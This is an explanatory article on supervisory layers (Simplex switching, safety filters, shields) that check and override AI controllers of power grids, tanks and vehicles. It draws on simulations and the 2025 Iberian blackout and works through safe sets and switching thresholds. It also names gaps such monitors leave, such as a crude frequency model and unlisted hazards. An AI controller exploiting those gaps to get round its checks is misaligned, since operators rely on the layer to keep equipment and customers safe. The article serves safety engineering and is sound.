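# Supervisory layers that constrain AI controllers in safety-critical infrastructure

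## What a supervisory layer is and where it sits

A supervisory layer is a separate component, usually a small program, that sits between an AI controller and the physical equipment. It checks each command the controller proposes, then passes it on, corrects it, rejects it or replaces it. Engineers have built such layers for aircraft and robots, and researchers are now testing them for chemical plants and power grids, mostly in simulation.

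*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a supervisory layer built for a simulated transmission grid in north-eastern North America, with 48 generators and 233 lines. Ten times a second, the AI controller, a neural network of the same family as language models, proposes a new output for every generator. A separate program takes about two milliseconds to estimate how much power each line would then carry and compare it with the line's emergency rating. The program also simulates the next second of grid frequency. If a line would exceed its rating, or the frequency would fall to 59.4 hertz (the point at which automatic devices start cutting off customers), the program blocks the proposal, and the ordinary automatic control that grids use today sets the outputs instead.

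The checker rejected about 1% of the AI's proposals on the grid the AI had trained for. Shamseldein then restored the grid's original inertia, the energy in its spinning machines that slows any change in frequency. The dynamics no longer matched those the AI had learned, and rejections rose to 99.9%, even though more inertia should make a grid easier to control. The grid stayed within its limits because the ordinary control was running it nearly all the time. It is unclear how many of the rejected commands would have done harm, because the simulator balances supply and demand at every step, which holds the frequency near 60 hertz under any controller.

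### How a grid is controlled

Safety-critical infrastructure runs on operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts this technology into levels. The lowest level is field devices, such as sensors and actuators. The second is local controllers, small computers that each regulate a single process automatically. The third is supervisory systems, chiefly SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), through which operators watch a process and send it commands. Site-wide systems are the next level up, followed by the business network. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how, in a grid control room, SCADA gathers voltages, frequency and power flows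 from across the network, and an energy management system helps operators act on them.

A fault on the grid sets off several mechanisms, each slower than the last. Protection acts first, when a relay that senses too much current trips a circuit breaker within 16 to 32 milliseconds (Mathur, 2026, *Thinking fast and slow*). If the grid loses a generator, supply falls short of demand, and the remaining generators make up the difference with energy from their own rotation, which slows them down. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the responses that follow. Over the next seconds, governors on the generators stop the fall in frequency, but leave it below normal. Automatic generation control brings the frequency back over tens of seconds to minutes. Dispatch is slower still and rearranges the whole schedule.

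Automatic generation control works area by area, each area having one operator who must match its generation to its demand. It computes an area control error,

$$\text{ACE} = \Delta P + b\,\Delta f,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the amount by which the area's net exports exceed their schedule, $\Delta f$ is the deviation in frequency and $b$ is a positive constant. It keeps adjusting the generators until the error is zero. When every area reaches zero, both the frequency and the exchanges between areas are back where they should be.

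Dispatch means deciding how much each generator, battery or flexible load produces or uses in the next interval. In its basic form it is a minimisation. With $P_i$ as the output of generator $i$, the operator looks for the outputs that minimise the total cost

$$\sum_i \left(\alpha_i P_i^2 + \beta_i P_i + \gamma_i\right),$$

where the coefficients describe what each generator costs to run. The outputs must add up to demand plus losses. Each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum and change no faster than its machinery allows, no line may carry more than its rating, and every voltage must stay within a band. What a generator finally receives is the sum of two terms, its scheduled output from dispatch and its share of the correction from automatic generation control.

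Shamseldein's AI controller does the second job, the correction, which leaves very little time for checking. A full simulation of 48 generators would take too long, so the checker uses a much cruder model. An AI controller that proposed dispatch schedules would leave minutes for the check. The level at which the AI enters therefore has a good deal of influence on how thorough a supervisory layer can be.

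### Why nobody can simply verify the AI

It is hard to prove by testing, before installation, that an AI controller is safe enough to run without a supervisory layer. Each decision of Shamseldein's controller depends on about 22,000 numbers (some 700 quantities at each of the last 32 time steps), and no test programme covers more than a small fraction of the possible combinations. Testing would also have to show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial that grew out of aerospace work, cites the commercial aviation standard, where "extremely improbable" means about once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years.

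Mathematical proof would avoid the counting problem, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, judge that formal methods scale badly to large models and that it is often hard to specify what such a model should satisfy. They add that a good benchmark score for the model does not show that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list the familiar ways neural networks go wrong: conditions differ from the training data, an attacker makes tiny changes to the input that produce a confident wrong answer, or the answer arrives late because the hardware favours average over worst-case speed. CISA also warns of drift, the slow loss of accuracy as a plant changes, and advises that language models "almost certainly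 should not be used to make safety decisions".

### The layer as a function

Hobbs and colleagues give up on verifying the AI and define the layer as a function. It takes the current state of the system, $x$, and the proposed command, $u_{\text{prop}}$, and returns the executed command:

$$u_{\text{exec}} = S(x, u_{\text{prop}}).$$

The function must first keep the system within its stated limits and, subject to that, keep $u_{\text{exec}}$ as close as possible to $u_{\text{prop}}$. When the proposed command is safe, the two are identical, so the AI controls the plant.

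The AI controller handles cost, efficiency and everything else that complicates the control problem. The supervisor $S$ contains only the limits and enough of a physical model to determine whether a command would break them. Safety is separated from performance because a single controller responsible for both is as hard to verify as its hardest part. With the two separated, engineers can replace or retrain the AI without changing the supervisor, which the safety argument depends on.

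A system can be within its limits and still be certain to break them. Suppose a car is at distance $d$ from a wall, moving towards it at speed $v$, with brakes that can slow it at a rate $a$. The constraint set contains every state in which no limit is currently broken, which here means $d \geq 0$. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour (an example from Hobbs and colleagues) is in the constraint set but will certainly crash. The safe set contains only the states from which the driver can still stop in time, those with $d \geq v^2/2a$. Similarly, every line in a grid can be below its rating while demand is climbing and no generator can ramp up fast enough to relieve the line that will overload next. A supervisory layer has to keep the system in the safe set, so it has to predict future states. Shamseldein's checker predicts one second ahead and sets no condition on the grid's state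 after that, so it is a weak guard against overloads that develop slowly.

Supervisory layers come in three forms, and later sections take each in turn:

- A switch hands control to a simpler, better verified backup controller when the AI's commands are no longer safe, as Shamseldein's checker does.
- A safety filter changes the proposed command as little as it can; in *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026), for instance, a power-flow check on a local network leads, where necessary, to the smallest uniform cut in the proposed power injections that restores the voltage and line limits.
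- A shield allows or refuses actions from a list of discrete choices, typically after a short simulation like the one-step look-ahead in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026).

Real designs mix them. Shamseldein's also trims any generator change above 300 megawatts per step before it decides whether to switch.

### What it is not

A different approach is to train the AI controller itself to behave safely. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to run 54 generators on a simulated transmission network. A controller trained only to reduce costs overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations, at a cost of £1.58 million a day. When training included penalties for each kind of violation, overloads fell to 6% and the cost rose to £3.50 million a day. This second controller still overloaded lines in 16% of evaluations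 with weaker lines and 9% with higher demand. The penalties greatly reduced overloads, but the remaining rates are still far above what a grid operator could accept. Penalties during training also can't guarantee that a controller will avoid violations in operation.

The two approaches work well together, though, because training can reduce how often the layer has to intervene. The layer refused every proposal from Shamseldein's first AI controller, which proposed absolute outputs. After the controller was redesigned to propose changes in output and penalized in training for large ones, refusals fell to about 1%.

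Protection relays predate AI controllers and their supervisory layers, and they stay in place beneath them. A relay disconnects equipment after a measurement at one location indicates a fault, whereas a supervisory layer checks a command before it takes effect. *OperAItor* (2026), on language models that operate a simulated chemical plant, shows that a command can name a real controller, stay within its permitted range, pass the interface, and still push the plant towards an emergency trip. In that design, the protective interlocks remain active whatever the command checker decides. They are the last defence, and operators much prefer not to rely on them because a trip protects the equipment by stopping it.

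The layer is an automatic system, not a human supervisor. Shamseldein's whole cycle of proposal and check takes about ten milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part. Dispatch is slow enough for a person to take part, and CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The layer can also supervise people, because the function $S$ is the same whether $u_{\text{prop}}$ comes from a pilot or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, the aircraft's automatic ground-collision system rolled the plane level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

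### Names in use

Several fields invented the idea independently, and the terminology is inconsistent. Run time assurance is the aerospace term and covers every form. Simplex is the form that switches between controllers. Nesti and colleagues describe its three parts as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Safety filter comes from control theory, and shield from reinforcement learning, where some researchers use it for any layer that corrects a learner's actions. In work on language-model agents, the layer is often called a validator. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) treats the choice of validator as the most consequential design decision, and distinguishes fast rule-based checks, which leave out dynamics, from simulations, which include them but take longer.

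The names of the parts are even more confusing. Hobbs and colleagues found "baseline controller" used for the untrusted controller, while in Shamseldein's design the baseline is the trusted fallback. The "supervisory" in SCADA refers to a control room overseeing local controllers, not to checking an AI.

### The central claim and its conditions

The claim that makes supervisory layers attractive is that engineers can verify the layer without verifying the AI. If $S$ returns a safe command for every state in the safe set and every possible proposal, then it does not matter how the proposal came about. Hobbs and colleagues draw two consequences: verification gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the AI changes. Both follow from the definition. The difficulty lies in building an $S$ that satisfies it, and that takes several things:

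- The model behind the check must match the plant. Shamseldein's estimate of line flows errs by a few megawatts on lines rated at 600 or more, which is fine. The frequency model, however, treats all 48 generators as one machine and cannot represent one region swinging against another. Shamseldein acknowledges this blind spot: a command that feeds such a swing would pass.
- The measurements must be right. Hobbs and colleagues point out that with a faulty navigation unit, a ground-collision system could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Shamseldein has yet to test late or corrupted measurements.
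- A safe command must exist, and the fallback must be able to carry it out. A layer that steps in too late finds the situation infeasible, meaning that no available command satisfies every limit.
- The layer must finish on time, and faults in the AI must not reach it. Nesti and colleagues run the two in isolated compartments of one computer for this reason.
- Someone must verify the layer itself, including the limits in it. Hobbs and colleagues put the worry as "who checks the checker?", and the usual answer is to keep the checker simple enough that people can.

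The claim also covers safety alone. A layer that refuses 99.9% of proposals satisfies it perfectly.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the layer adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers, and that it does not remove the need for some confidence in the AI. They recommend that designers first ask whether a simple controller could do the job, and use one if it could. In Shamseldein's simulation, ordinary control already kept the area control error close to zero, and generation cost about 2% more under the AI, a difference well within the spread between runs. On those figures, it would be sensible to leave the AI out, and the argument for including it has to come from grids that ordinary control handles less well.

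## Deciding what the AI may command and writing down the limits

An operator who does want an AI controller on the grid has to settle two things before anyone designs a supervisory layer: which commands the controller may issue, and which limits the layer will hold it to. The layer enforces only what somebody has written down. The work goes in roughly this order:

1. List every command the AI may issue, with its range, its fastest rate of change and how often the AI may repeat it. The layer refuses everything else. A dispatch controller has to set the output of generators and batteries, but it has no need to open circuit breakers, alter relay settings or edit the limits.
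2. Work out how each command could cause harm. As the chemical plant in *OperAItor* showed, a permitted range is not enough.
3. For each kind of harm, choose a variable that the operator can measure and set a limit on it.
4. Estimate the time to harm, which runs from the breach of the limit to the damage, and compare it with the time a remedy takes.
5. Add a margin for delay and error.

### Finding the ways a command can cause harm

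People who list dangers from memory tend to list the ones they have already seen, so step 2 needs a method. A widely used one is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analysts first name the losses they want to avoid, such as a blackout or a burnt-out transformer, and the hazardous states that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and which measurements come back. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe.

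Take a command that cuts a solar plant from 400 to 200 megawatts. The plant also absorbs reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Too much reactive power in an area raises the voltage there. This plant absorbs it in proportion to its output. STPA gives four ways for the command to go wrong:

- The AI fails to give it. The line out of the region stays above its rating.
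- The AI gives it at a bad moment. The plant absorbs less reactive power, and a voltage that was already high rises further.
- The timing or order is wrong. The solar plant drops within seconds, the gas plant that should replace it needs ten minutes, and the frequency falls in between.
- It lasts too long or ends too soon. The cut is still in force when demand recovers, and the grid uses up the reserve it was holding for a breakdown.

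Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each of these. The AI may be relying on a voltage reading that is two minutes old, or the plant may make a change in two seconds that the AI expected to take five minutes. In the second case, nothing has broken. An AI controller can do harm while working exactly as designed, which is the main reason to use STPA on one. The method still depends on what the analysts know. A team that didn't know how the plant handles reactive power would miss the voltage hazard.

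### From a hazard to a number

For the voltage hazard, the variable is the voltage at a substation. Suppose that nearby generators disconnect themselves at 435 kilovolts. If the voltage can rise at a rate $r$, the remedy takes a time $\tau$ to work and the measurement may be wrong by $e$, the limit has to sit below 435 by a margin of at least

$$m = r\tau + e.$$

The research institute EPRI found in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that some voltages in Spain rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds on the day of the 2025 blackout. At that rate, half a kilovolt per second, a remedy that works in 20 seconds and a measurement error of 2 kilovolts require a margin of 12 kilovolts, which puts the limit at 423. If the remedy takes three minutes, the margin is 92 kilovolts and the limit falls far below the 400 at which the grid normally runs. No choice of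 limit can make up for a remedy that slow, so the operator has to find a faster one or stop the voltage from rising so quickly.

### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs and colleagues give the general form. Each limit becomes a function $g_i(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that stays at or above zero while the limit holds, so a ceiling of 420 kilovolts becomes $420 - V \geq 0$. The constraint set is then

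$$C = \{x : g_i(x) \geq 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The safe set $K$ is a part of $C$ that the system, under a given controller, never leaves:

$$K \subseteq C, \qquad x(t_0) \in K \Rightarrow x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \geq t_0.$$

The car approaching a wall at speed $v$, with brakes that slow it at a rate $a$, needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, but that leaves out the layer's own delay. If the layer needs $\tau$ seconds to notice and act, the car first covers another $v\tau$. With $d$ as the distance to the wall, the safe set shrinks to

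$$K = \{(d,v) : d \geq v\tau + v^2/2a\}.$$

A car travelling at 100 miles an hour, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, takes 125 metres to stop. A one-second delay before braking adds 45 metres. A car 150 metres from a wall would therefore stop in time if the brakes came on at once, but would crash if they came on a second late.

Ramp rates produce the same gap in dispatch. Suppose demand is about to climb by 20 megawatts a minute for half an hour, and the generators can add only 15. The grid is within every limit at the start, but after 30 minutes it is 150 megawatts short, and the generators need ten more minutes to catch up. The starting state is therefore outside the safe set unless something can cover the shortfall, such as a charged battery that can deliver 150 megawatts and a total of 50 megawatt-hours. The safe set depends on the means of control as well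 as on the limits.

Nobody can write down $K$ as a formula for a whole grid. Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for deriving such a formula scale badly and often yield a set much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the backup controller from the present state for a fixed time. The state counts as safe if the simulation stays within every limit and ends somewhere the system can remain indefinitely. For a car, that can mean being parked, while for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, designers use a circle that it can keep flying. A grid cannot stop either, so the nearest equivalent is a schedule it can hold, with enough reserve and ramping room to meet future demand. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

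### The limits for electricity dispatch

In the table, $P_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $D$ is demand, $L$ is losses, $R_i$ is a ramp rate, $F_\ell$ is the flow on line $\ell$, $r_i$ is the spare capacity that unit $i$ can deliver quickly, and $V_k$ is the voltage at substation $k$. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Limit | In symbols | What happens beyond it | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
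| Supply and demand balance | $\sum_i P_i = D + L$ | Frequency drifts until automatic devices cut off customers or generators | Seconds |
| Unit output | $P_i^{\min} \leq P_i \leq P_i^{\max}$ | The unit cannot follow its schedule, or trips | Minutes |
| Ramp rate | $\lvert P_i(t+\Delta t) - P_i(t) \rvert \leq R_i\,\Delta t$ | The unit lags behind, or moves faster than the rest of the grid can follow | Seconds to minutes |
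| Line rating | $\lvert F_\ell \rvert \leq F_\ell^{\max}$ | The conductor heats and sags until a relay trips it | Minutes |
| Reserve | $\sum_{i \neq j} r_i \geq P_j$ for every unit $j$ | Nothing, until a unit fails | Seconds after the failure |
| Voltage | $V_k^{\min} \leq V_k \leq V_k^{\max}$ | Generators and customers disconnect; equipment suffers damage | Seconds |
| State after any single loss (N-1 rule) | Flow and voltage limits hold after each loss $c$ | Nothing, until the loss; then further equipment may trip | Seconds to minutes |

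Reserve and the N-1 rule are the easiest to leave out, because a grid that breaks them looks normal. A gas turbine's ramp limit describes what the machine can do, but a solar plant can change its output within seconds, so the operator has to impose a limit for the sake of the grid. EPRI reports that Denmark limits the ramp rate of each group of generators to between 1% and 20% of its capacity per minute, while Spain had no uniform figure in April 2025.

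### What a check of line flows would have missed in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the blackout had no single root cause and was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage. No AI controller was listed among the causes, but the case is relevant to AI control because ordinary dispatch commands helped to bring the grid down while most of the usual limits still held.

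The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power started to oscillate across the grid. To damp the oscillations, operators reconnected lines and cut exports to France and Portugal. The export cuts reduced output mainly at solar plants in southern Spain, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). This lower output raised the voltage in two ways. The plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less. The long lines to the north also carried less power, and a lightly loaded line consumes less reactive power.

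A supervisory layer that checked only line flows would have approved the export cuts, because they reduced the load on the lines even as the grid approached collapse.

Adding a voltage limit would have helped less than one might expect. In the minute before 12:33, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Then a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records 417.9 kilovolts on the transformer's transmission side at that moment, below even the 420-kilovolt ceiling used in most of Europe. The excess was probably on the low-voltage side, where the transformer had not adjusted quickly enough. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts tripped near Badajoz, where the last reading was 434.0 kilovolts, just under the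 Spanish ceiling of 435. By then, a layer with the European limit would have raised the alarm, with about eight seconds left before the collapse, but a layer with the Spanish limit would not have.

The Spanish limit also left almost no margin, because the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and some tripped below those voltages. A chapter of the panel's report, reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), puts the voltage at more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, which was too short to count as a violation on the official incident scale, where the threshold is 30 seconds.

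The N-1 rule did not reveal the danger either. Regional coordination centres had found no violations in their planning checks, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica argues that events went far beyond the rule, counting up to "N-12", or twelve failures. That count makes the rule look better than it should, because most of the later trips were consequences of earlier ones. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher for the rest. An N-1 study that assumes the surviving generators will stay connected can pass a grid in which one loss leads to all the others. The study would reveal this only if it included the voltages at which generators actually disconnect.

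So the table needs more rows for a grid like this one. The most important is a minimum reserve of reactive power that responds to voltage automatically. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, a larger reactive margin could have prevented the cascade. Spain had switchable reactors that absorb reactive power, but people switched them by hand, and only about 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32. Another row should limit how fast the voltage may change. EPRI argues that limits on its magnitude alone are no longer enough. A third should cap the combined ramp of all plants in an area, because many small, permissible changes can add up to a dangerous one.

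The parties disagree about blame. Red Eléctrica stresses that conventional generators failed to absorb the reactive power they were required to. EPRI, whose study the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, puts more weight on the lack of automatic equipment and on the more than one hundred manual switching actions that morning. ENTSO-E's panel lists both weak generator response and manually switched reactors among the causes. Under either explanation, the grid was short of fast reactive power and no limit made the shortage visible.

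The blackout also shows why the hazard analysis has to cover the fallback. As the frequency fell below 49.5 hertz, automatic schemes began disconnecting demand, the standard response to a shortage of generation. Disconnecting demand also raises the voltage, which worsened the overvoltage that had started the problem.

### Hazards that do not fit an inequality

Written limits can cover only hazards that someone has thought of. Grid operators in Spain could not observe most rooftop solar systems, which disconnected in large numbers as the voltage rose before the blackout. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing every decision rule against the worst disturbance within a defined range, so that the design accounts for risks outside the model. This is worth doing, but somebody still has to define the range, and it probably would not have included a blackout from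 overvoltage.

Near misses are a better source. Shortly after 11:00 on the same morning, voltages at some Spanish substations rose by about 30 kilovolts in five minutes. Transformers supplying the railway tripped, although the transmission voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica now describes this as a possible prelude to what followed. ENTSO-E's panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, and each investigation could add a row to the table. Until then, keeping the AI's commands small, slow and within conditions the grid has already experienced offers crude protection against unknown hazards.

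When there is too little power for everyone, the balance equation determines how many megawatts to disconnect, but not which customers. An AI controller that minimises cost might pick the same poor district every time. Spain's automatic scheme has a fixed order. It disconnects pumps at hydroelectric plants first, when grid frequency falls to 49.5 and 49.3 hertz, then industrial customers and local networks at 49. A supervisory layer can easily enforce such an order, or a rule that no district loses power twice before every other has lost it once, but physics does not determine which order to use. Dai and colleagues separate structural constraints, such as capacity and stability, from semantic ones, which include fairness. Engineers can derive the structural constraints from the equipment, but someone with public authority has to choose the semantic ones in advance and be accountable for that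 choice.

### When a supervisory layer is the wrong tool

The layer works by refusing a command and substituting a safe action, so it is of no use when no safe action exists. By 12:33:18 on the day of the blackout, Spain had lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation, and it is doubtful that any command available to the operators would have kept the grid within its limits. A layer has to act while a fallback still exists, which it cannot do if the hazard develops faster than it can measure, check and respond.

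Some fallbacks are also safe only for a limited time. Holding the last approved schedule is safe for a few minutes, but it becomes riskier as demand moves away from the forecast. Starting a gas plant as a fallback would have taken Red Eléctrica an hour and a half, the start-up time of the unit it selected shortly before the blackout.

In these cases it is better for the operator to remove the command from the AI's list, or to change the plant so that a fallback exists, for instance by letting the reactors switch on automatically. ENTSO-E's panel recommends automatic reactor switching and generators that respond directly to voltage. Neither requires an AI controller or a supervisory layer. A layer is also a poor choice when the hazard depends on something no instrument measures, because the check will pass whatever the AI proposes.

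### Direct control or advice only

Some engineers would keep the AI off the control path and let it only advise. A working group of equipment suppliers took this position on generative AI in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing that the International Society of Automation published without adopting it as an official view. The group rules out autonomous control by generative AI where failure would have serious consequences. A person, the "command broker", must make the final decision. The group's reasons are that a generative model can respond differently to the same input and is too complex for any method to verify completely. The group is less concerned about conventional machine learning, which it regards as deterministic, but it would restrict any AI that affects the balancing of supply and demand.

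Determinism seems to be the wrong dividing line. A neural network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be dangerous if nobody tested that input. Shamseldein's controller, with its 22,000 input numbers, is equally hard to verify whether or not it is deterministic. The suppliers' own history also supports using supervisory layers. In the 1990s, engineers upgrading nuclear plants found that the new digital controllers had too much code to verify. For certain very high-impact systems, the solution was to wrap the controller in a simple logic device that engineers could test completely.

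The stronger objection is that rare failures can do most of the harm. Dai and colleagues cite the engineer Cummings, for whom generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems", and add that good average performance is weak evidence of safety when one unusual day accounts for most of the harm. A supervisory layer answers this objection only for the hazards on its list. Before the April 2025 blackout, a reasonable list for the Spanish grid could easily have omitted the hazard that caused it, and an AI controller trained to cut costs might have exposed the grid to that hazard more often than human operators do.

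Those who favour direct control point to speed and scale. The Spanish grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped, which is too little time for operators to act on advice. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, add that the mix of choices by consumers and industry now exceeds what people can process, partly because data centres draw power according to their computing load rather than the weather. Stewart and colleagues would match the degree of autonomy to the consequences, with fallbacks and conditions for manual control for high-stakes actions and more automation for the rest. Dai and colleagues, despite their doubts about generative models, would also let autonomy expand if each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a prepared response and a named person to take over.

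Speed is a weaker reason to give an AI direct control than it seems. In those 27 seconds, Spain lacked simple automatic voltage control, which engineers already know how to build and verify. Dispatch decisions are minutes apart, which gives a person time to approve a schedule, although that approval may not be a real check. Scale is the best reason for direct control, because an operator can review a schedule for 50 power stations but not separate commands to 100,000 home batteries. Each of those commands is small and reversible, and having a battery stop charging or discharging is usually a safe fallback. The remaining danger is that all the batteries respond at once, so the first limit to write down is on their combined ramp.

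## Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex design is the bluntest way to enforce a written limit. It disconnects the AI controller shortly before the controller would break the limit and lets a backup run the equipment. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, though not for AI. According to Nesti and colleagues, it was meant for trying out new, complicated controllers on safety-critical systems, and later for updating the software of systems that were already running. Sha also co-wrote *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recent version for self-driving vehicles.

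A Simplex layer repeats the same cycle at every check:

1. The AI controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the state that this command would produce by the next check.
3. The monitor tests whether the backup controller, starting from that predicted state, could keep every limit from then on.
4. If it could, the AI's command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller's command does.
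5. While the backup is in control, the monitor also tests a separate condition for handing control back.

With $F(x,u)$ as the predicted next state, $u_b$ as the backup's command and $K$ as the safe set under that backup, the switching rule is

$$u_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{prop}}) \in K \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Hobbs and colleagues show that the system never leaves $K$ by considering two cases. If the AI's command goes through, the monitor has already checked that the next state is in $K$. If the backup acts, the next state is in $K$ because the backup keeps the system there once it is inside. The argument assumes nothing about the AI. The quality of the backup matters because a weak backup has a small safe set, so the monitor has to take control from the AI earlier.

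### Where to put the switching point

Suppose the water in a tank must stay below 10 metres. The level can rise by up to 0.2 metres a minute, and the monitor reads the gauge once a minute. The backup closes an inlet valve, which takes three minutes to stop the rise. The gauge may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres.

Now take the worst case. The monitor reads a level just under the switching point $h$ and leaves the AI in control. The true level may already be 0.1 metres higher than the reading. It can rise by 0.2 metres before the next reading and by another 0.6 while the valve closes. The switching point must therefore satisfy

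$$h + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 \leq 10,$$

which gives $h = 9.1$ metres. In general, for a limit $H$, a gauge error $e$, a maximum rate of rise $r$, a time $T$ between checks and a time $\tau$ for the backup to work,

$$h = H - e - r(T + \tau).$$

The time between checks is easy to forget. A designer who didn't allow for it would switch at 9.3 metres, and the water could then reach 10.2 metres. That would happen only if a reading fell just short of the switching point while the gauge read low and the inflow was at its maximum, so the tank might run for years before anyone discovered the mistake.

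A slower backup lowers the switching point by 0.2 metres for every extra minute:

| Time the backup needs | Switching point |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.5 m |
| 3 minutes | 9.1 m |
| 10 minutes | 7.7 m |
| 30 minutes | 3.7 m |

An AI that saves money by filling the tank when electricity is cheap needs the space at the top. A ten-minute valve leaves it with 1.4 metres less storage than a three-minute valve. With a thirty-minute valve, the AI would have control only when the tank was nearly two-thirds empty, and a faster valve would probably save more money than a better AI.

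The monitor can recover some of the lost space by checking the proposed command as well as the level. The 9.1-metre rule is based on the AI always filling at full speed. If the AI proposes to hold the level steady for the next minute, the monitor doesn't need to allow for a 0.2-metre rise in that minute and can safely let the command through at any reading below 9.3 metres. This works only if the monitor can predict the command's effect. All of these figures also depend on the level never rising faster than 0.2 metres a minute. If a storm or a burst pipe upstream can make it rise faster, the switch comes too late.

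### Handing control back

In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it has taken over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). This suits a test of a new controller, but a water works would lose its AI after the AI's first mistake. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control to the AI. An unlatched layer returns it as soon as the condition that triggered the switch has cleared. A latched layer waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state of the plant or approval from a person.

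The unlatched rule can cause rapid switching. In the tank, the backup lowers the level to 9.09 metres, the AI resumes filling, and a minute later the backup is closing the valve again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment. Nesti and colleagues add that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller would be stable alone.

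The usual fix is to return control to the AI at a lower threshold than the one that triggers the switch. The gap between the two thresholds must be larger than the difference that gauge error can create between readings. With an error of 0.1 metres in either direction, two readings of still water can differ by 0.2 metres, so a return at 8.95 metres would still allow false switches. If the AI regains control at 8.5 metres, the water takes about three minutes to reach the switching point again, even when filling at full speed. Another fix is to blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary, which is a step towards correcting commands gradually.

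Phan and colleagues propose two more general conditions for returning control to the AI. The monitor can simulate the AI in control for some time and return control only if this would not trigger another switch, or it can wait until the plant is a chosen distance from the switching boundary. They used the simulation condition for a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, and the distance condition for a small rover, and found that the exact settings made little difference. The choice of condition does not affect the safety argument, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the AI regains control. A bad condition mainly causes wear and reduces performance.

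Even with a good switching rule, an AI that isn't retrained will probably repeat its mistake under the same conditions. Neural Simplex therefore retrains the AI while the backup runs the plant. At each step, the AI proposes a command that is tested only in simulation. The learning algorithm penalises the command heavily if it would have led to a state from which the backup could not recover.

An AI controller can become dependent on a backup's corrections if it learns from them during training. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using two standard learning algorithms and a million time steps each. In one version, the backup's action replaced every unrecoverable action, and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller learned from its own unrecoverable action with a penalty attached. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the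 controllers that had learned from replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those that had learned from penalties never did.

Retraining helps only if the AI was at fault. If a broken gauge caused the switch, the AI would be learning from false data.

### When the backup itself is unsafe

A backup controller is safe only from certain starting states, and the AI's actions determine which state the backup inherits. Suppose the backup for a dispatch controller covers a shortfall by discharging batteries. An AI that has sold all the stored energy by six in the evening can be within every limit and still leave the backup with nothing to discharge. The monitor therefore has to check the batteries' charge as well.

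The backup's memory can also cause trouble. If automatic generation control runs in the background while the AI is in control, it accumulates corrections that never reach the generators and may send them all at once when it takes over. Engineers avoid this by continually resetting the backup to match the commands the plant is executing.

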